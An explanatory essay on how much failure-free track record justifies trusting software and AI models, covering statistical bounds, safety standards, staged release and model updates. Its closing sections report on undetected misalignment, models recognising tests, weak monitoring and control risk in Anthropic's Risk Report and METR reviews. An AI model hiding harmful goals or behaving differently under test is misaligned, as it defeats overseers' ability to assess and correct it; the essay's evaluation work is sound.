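Whether an output is safe also depends on where people use the model. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, a program is good at telling Covid-19 patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Suppose it flags patients with either disease at the same rate and never flags healthy people. In a hospital with one SARS patient for every 1,000 Covid patients, a flagged patient has about a 0.1% chance of having SARS. If there is one for every four, the chance is 20%. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is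 nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. A correct diagnosis could then be safe in the first hospital and unsafe in the second, even with the same program and the same x-ray.

He doesn't give a figure for the threshold, and similarity between images is a poor substitute for one. A patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to the left, which might have changed almost every pixel in the x-ray. In most hospitals, there is only a remote possibility that a hacker would have replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, even though the two images would be identical.

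Testing in varied settings gives some evidence of safety, because a situation that one hospital has not yet faced may be common in another. A test at a hospital with many SARS patients would expose the program's weakness before SARS reached the first hospital. But new settings can all share the same misleading pattern. Gulls usually appear in photographs with water behind them, and warblers usually don't, so a program that looked only at the background could do well at telling them apart in photographs from a hundred places.

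Testers can break the pattern by putting a warbler in front of water. Vandenburgh describes researchers who similarly combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' x-rays. The Covid program did worse on these images, which showed that it was relying partly on the background. Such tests need care, because the editing itself may also cause a program to fail.

However, relying on an irrelevant feature isn't always unsafe. Vandenburgh imagines a program that must report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if the total is above 0.5. When x is 1, y affects the total, so a tool for explaining the program's decisions might highlight y as a problem. But the total is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, so the program is always right. Changing y and checking the answer would show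 this.

A model also doesn't have to withstand every possible trick. Researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, but people can also mistake a mule painted with stripes for a zebra, and they can still recognize zebras at an ordinary zoo. In Vandenburgh's view, tampering matters only where it is likely enough. A hospital that controls access to its scans may not need a model that can resist tampering, but a social media company trying to detect fake accounts probably does.

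## How much is enough for a given use

A hospital can tolerate more mistakes from a program that decides which scans a radiologist reads first than from one that decides which patients to send home. Each program needs a clean record whose length depends on how much a correct output helps and how much harm a failure would do.

Suppose each correct output brings a benefit B and each failure brings a loss L. With a failure rate of p, the average gain per use is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive when p is below B/(B + L), or about B/L when L is much larger than B. By the rule of three, it takes about 3L/B trials without a failure to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on p down to B/L. That is about 300 trials if the loss is 100 times the benefit, and about 30,000 if it is 10,000 times the benefit.

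These figures assume that nothing goes wrong without the model, which is rarely true. Suppose the scan program saves $20 of a radiologist's time on each scan, and a missed tumour costs $200,000. A miss costs 10,000 times what the program saves per scan, so the hospital would need 30,000 clean scans if the radiologist never missed a tumour. But if the radiologist would miss a tumour on 1 scan in 1,000, the program pays for itself as long as it misses one on fewer than 1.1 scans in 1,000. Showing that takes only about 2,700 clean scans.

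The factor of 3 comes from requiring 95% confidence. A hospital that only wanted to benefit on average could use the expected failure rate instead. With a uniform prior and a ratio of 10,000, it would start using the program after about 10,000 clean scans.

It is often easier to make failures less harmful than to show that they are rarer. Srivastava divides the expected loss into the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure causes harm despite the safeguards, and the average severity of the harm, and asks for separate evidence on each. If the program reads 299 scans without a failure, the hospital can set an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate. If radiologists then catch all of 299 planted mistakes, the upper limit on the share they miss is also 1%. Together, these results show with at least 90% confidence that harmful failures occur in at most 1 in 10,000 scans. This takes about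 600 trials instead of 30,000. It works only if the planted mistakes resemble real ones and the radiologists are as alert in normal use, when the program is nearly always right, as they were in the test.

### Who decides what counts as enough

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence was strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so scientists can't avoid judging that too. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk.

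The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let the people who act on it weigh the consequences. One hypothesis can have many uses, and the scientist may not know what they are. A program that fails on 1 scan in 1,000 may be good enough for sorting a research archive but not for screening patients, so a single verdict of "reliable" would be wrong for some users.

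Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports that probability, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a further claim about that confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion, partly because scientists must put their results in a form policymakers can use.

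For track records, Jeffrey's advice is mostly good. A tester who publishes the number of trials and failures lets each user calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at their chosen confidence level. But the tester has already decided what counts as a failure and what to do with doubtful cases. Researchers who compared Waymo's crashes with human drivers' crashes, for example, had to decide whether to count a crash after which someone complained of pain but left the scene. Leaving out doubtful cases makes the model look safer, and whether that is acceptable depends partly on how bad it would be to miss a real failure. Regulators also have to approve or refuse a product, so they can't leave the whole decision to users.

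### Why there is no general number

John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that no universal rule determines how much evidence an inductive inference needs, because facts about the particular subject, rather than the inference's general form, justify it. In his example, chemists who find that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can infer that all bismuth does. A few samples of wax don't justify an inference of the same form about all wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures, while samples of an element such as bismuth generally have the same melting point.

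Software shows how widely the necessary track record can vary. If a program has no memory and always gives the same output for the same input, one correct answer settles that input for good. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) describe an imaginary program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so the program fails after 65,535 correct runs. Just before the failure, the rule of three would give a ceiling of about 1 in 22,000 on the chance of failure per run. Another of their imaginary programs can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then fail the next day.

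The rule of three still holds if Norton's argument is right, because the rule is a theorem about independent trials with a constant failure rate. To use it, a tester needs a fact that makes the theorem apply, such as that the hospital chose its test scans at random from the scans the program will be used on. Knowing that fact usually takes evidence too. On Norton's view, the tester therefore has to ask how the trials arose before asking how many there were.

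### The safety standard and software "proven in use"

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels. An advisory annex gives the amount of failure-free operation that existing software needs to qualify for each level. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives figures a tenth as large. The table shows both sets of figures at 95% confidence.

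| Level | Failures per demand must be below | Clean demands (annex) | Clean demands (Ladkin and Littlewood) | Clean hours for continuous use (annex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 300 | 30 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 300 | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 3 billion |

Both columns are calculated with the rule of three. Each level covers a range of failure rates, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for level 3. The annex requires enough trials to show that the failure rate is no higher than the bottom of the range, while Ladkin and Littlewood require only enough to show that it is no higher than the top.

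The choice of requirement can decide whether a product passes. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system at level 3 and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. That is more than three times the 30 million hours Ladkin and Littlewood require, but only a third of what the annex requires.

They think the client's argument usually fails anyway, because a trial of an operating system is everything that happens between startup and shutdown, including the timing of every input, rather than an hour of running. Such a sequence hardly ever occurs twice. They also require perfect detection of failures and an "identical" distribution of inputs in future use. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If the old users never entered that combination and the new ones occasionally do, the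 software will fail despite its clean record.

Many uses don't require future inputs to be distributed identically to those in the record. If a share w of future inputs is of a kind missing from the record, and the rest are distributed as before, the failure rate can rise by at most w. When the limit is 1 failure in 100, a share of 1 in 10,000 hardly matters, but at level 4 the same share could produce as many failures as the limit allows.

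Small differences can also be hard to notice. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a developer who had tried to make sure some software didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Daniels and Tudor reject failure rates for software more generally because software doesn't corrode or wear out like metal parts, and if it fails in certain circumstances, it always fails when they are exactly repeated. Ladkin and Littlewood agree that failures repeat in this way, but say that probability still applies because nobody knows when those circumstances will come up. They seem right, since people can give odds on a shuffled pack of cards for the same reason. Daniels and Tudor are more convincing when they argue that the probability often isn't constant. For example, running a million copies of a program for an hour each doesn't show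 that one copy can run for two hours. But they are wrong that the mathematics works only for records with no failures, as Littlewood and Wright's rules for the reactor software show.

The standards disagree in much the same way. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from how the software was developed, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Daniels and Tudor report that companies are pressing regulators to accept software for critical uses based on its service history. That might be reasonable if the software meets Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions. A reactor protection system that returns to the same starting state after every demand can meet them, and a program that reads each scan separately might too. An AI agent that carries notes from one task to the next probably can't, unless its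 testers count the whole series of tasks as one trial.

### Sample sizes in medicine

A model that predicts risks can't be judged by counting its errors, because a single outcome doesn't show whether a prediction was right. If the model predicts a 10% risk of death for a patient who then dies, the prediction may still have been right. Medical statisticians therefore choose a sample large enough to measure the model's performance as precisely as they need.

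For many years, the usual advice was to test a model on at least 100 patients who had the event and 100 who didn't. In 2021 the statistician Richard Riley and colleagues proposed calculating the number for each model. One of their criteria concerns the ratio of observed to predicted events. If φ is the share of patients who have the event and s is the standard error wanted for the logarithm of the ratio, the number of patients is

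n = (1 − φ) / (φs²).

Measuring the ratio to within about 10% requires s to be 0.051. If 10% of patients have the event, this takes about 3,460 patients, of whom 346 have it. If 1% do, it takes about 38,000 patients. With 100 events among 1,000 patients, the margin would be nearly 20%.

Riley and colleagues have further criteria for how well the model ranks patients, how its errors vary with the predicted risk, and how useful it is for decisions. Each criterion gives a minimum sample size, and a study needs the largest of them. The last criterion involves the same weighing of consequences as B and L. A doctor who would treat anyone with a risk above 10% is in effect judging one missed case to be as bad as nine unnecessary treatments.

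### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, if its runs are independent. The second figure may matter more for a customer-service agent that handles the same type of request all day. τ-bench, a 2024 test of such agents, measures the chance that an agent completes a task on all k attempts. An agent using GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than 25% of the retail tasks on all eight attempts.

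The average success rate isn't enough to calculate this measure. If an agent has a 90% chance on every task, it completes 43% of tasks eight times out of eight. If it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, it completes 90% of them. The test therefore has to repeat each task. If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts, the usual estimate for that task is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n were all successes:

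C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Nine successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 20% for eight in a row. This looks harsh next to 43%, but ten successes give 100%, and over many tests the estimates average out correctly. Simply raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give an average of about 55% for an agent whose true figure is 43%.

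To have a 90% chance of succeeding k times in a row, an agent can fail on at most about one run in 9.5 × k. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 28 × k runs without a failure, which is 228 runs for eight successes in a row and about 28,000 for a thousand. A programmer who can check the agent's work automatically and let it try again needs a much shorter record, because one success in eight attempts is enough. An agent that succeeds on only half its runs will succeed at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time.

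### Releasing a model in stages

With a uniform prior on its failure rate, a model that has completed n uses without a failure has about a 50% chance of failing at least once in the next n uses, but only about a 9% chance in the next n/10. This is the usual argument for releasing a model gradually, increasing the total number of uses by perhaps 10% at a time.

Small stages limit how many people use a faulty model before anyone can stop it, but they don't make a first failure less likely eventually. After about seven stages of 10%, the total number of uses has doubled, and the chance of a failure along the way is again about 50%. The protection also depends on noticing failures quickly. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. In that time, a company adding 10% to its total uses every week would reach 2.6 times its original total.

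A trial can be worthwhile even when each use in it is expected to lose money. Suppose a model is equally likely to be good, failing on 1 use in 100,000, or bad, failing on 1 in 100. Each use is worth B, and a failure costs 10,000B. Releasing the model for all of a million possible uses at once would lose about 49B per use on average. Suppose the company instead tries it on 1,000 uses, abandons it at the first failure, and otherwise releases it fully. The trial loses about 4,500B on average, but it nearly always exposes a bad model and rarely rejects a good one. The whole plan is expected to gain about 440,000B.

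The people in the first stage may not share in that gain. A hospital can avoid putting them at risk by running the program alongside its radiologists for a while without acting on its answers.

### Checking the results continuously

Companies monitor a model in use continuously and act when the results look good or bad. An ordinary 95% bound is valid for only one look, at a time chosen in advance, so the hospital that extended its test after a failure was more likely to pass a bad program. A confidence sequence gives a new bound after every trial, and the chance that any of the bounds is wrong is at most 5%. Herbert Robbins and other statisticians developed the idea in the late 1960s.

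One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the program's failure rate is below 1%. Each success multiplies her money by 0.998/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 1/5. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, these bets are fair, and if it is higher, she loses on average. A theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that in either case she has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If she reaches $20 at any point, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

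| Failures so far | Trials needed, with the test chosen in advance | Trials needed, checking continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |

In the middle column, the hospital has to choose one row before it starts, while in the last column it can stop as soon as it meets the requirement in any row. These bets suit a program that fails on 0.2% of scans, which would pass after about 620 scans on average. To get a ceiling on the failure rate rather than a pass mark, the gambler makes similar bets against every possible rate. The ceiling is the lowest rate for which she has won $20 against every higher rate.

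A hospital that will abandon the program at its first failure can check the results after every trial without running extra trials. The 3/n ceiling is valid at each check, because a bad program gets only one attempt at a clean run. The extra trials in the table are needed only if the hospital wants the option of continuing after a failure.

### When the model changes

A confidence sequence corrects for frequent checking but not for a new version of the model. Daniels and Tudor take the strict view that any change restarts the record unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data, and that the record applies only to the hardware used in the test.

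An update can change a model's answers a great deal. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. But all the numbers were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that the March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, whether or not it was, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. Neither version had much ability to recognise primes, so that ability had probably not declined. The March version's record was a poor guide to both its ability and the next version's answers.

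An update can also improve the overall score while breaking things that used to work. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 8%, the new version may fail only on cases the old one also got wrong, or only on cases it got right. If the failures are all new, users who had learned when to distrust the old version would be worse off.

Developers can often recover much of the old record by running the new version on the same inputs. Suppose radiologists have confirmed the old scan program's answers, "tumour" or "healthy", on 30,000 scans. If the new version gives the same answers, it has a clean record of its own, and nobody has to read the scans again. This holds only if the developers didn't use those scans to train or choose the new version, and if the scans still resemble current ones. Agents are harder to test this way, because an agent that takes a different first step may need information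 that the old log doesn't contain.

Srivastava proposes keeping only the part of the record that still applies. Each piece of evidence would have an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, such as the model, its instructions and its tools. Changing the model behind a refund agent would cancel the results about how well the agent judges claims, but not a test showing that a separate program blocks refunds above a limit. Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether these proposals lead to better decisions.

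### Using earlier models as evidence about new ones

AI companies also use the record of their earlier models to argue that new ones are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe misalignment, meaning harmful goals or tendencies that its developers didn't intend, is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its newer ones. If each earlier model counts as one trial, the record is short. Even if a company had released 20 models and knew that all were fine, the rule of succession would give the next one a 1 in 22 chance of being misaligned. Anthropic has other evidence, but it acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

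Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this evidence for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess matched Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

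The evidence was therefore good enough to support a best guess about the current models but not to rule out misalignment. When the possible loss is catastrophic, 3L/B is far more trials than anyone could run, so the argument for trusting a model has to rest on something other than a count of successes. It can reasonably rest on the model's limited capability, but that becomes harder to demonstrate as models improve. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. A test can set such a bound only if it includes tasks that are too hard for the model, and METR said it would need to develop more such tasks. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

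METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even for a period of months. A company that argues risk is low because its models have limited capability would have to repeat the argument, with harder tests, for each more capable model.
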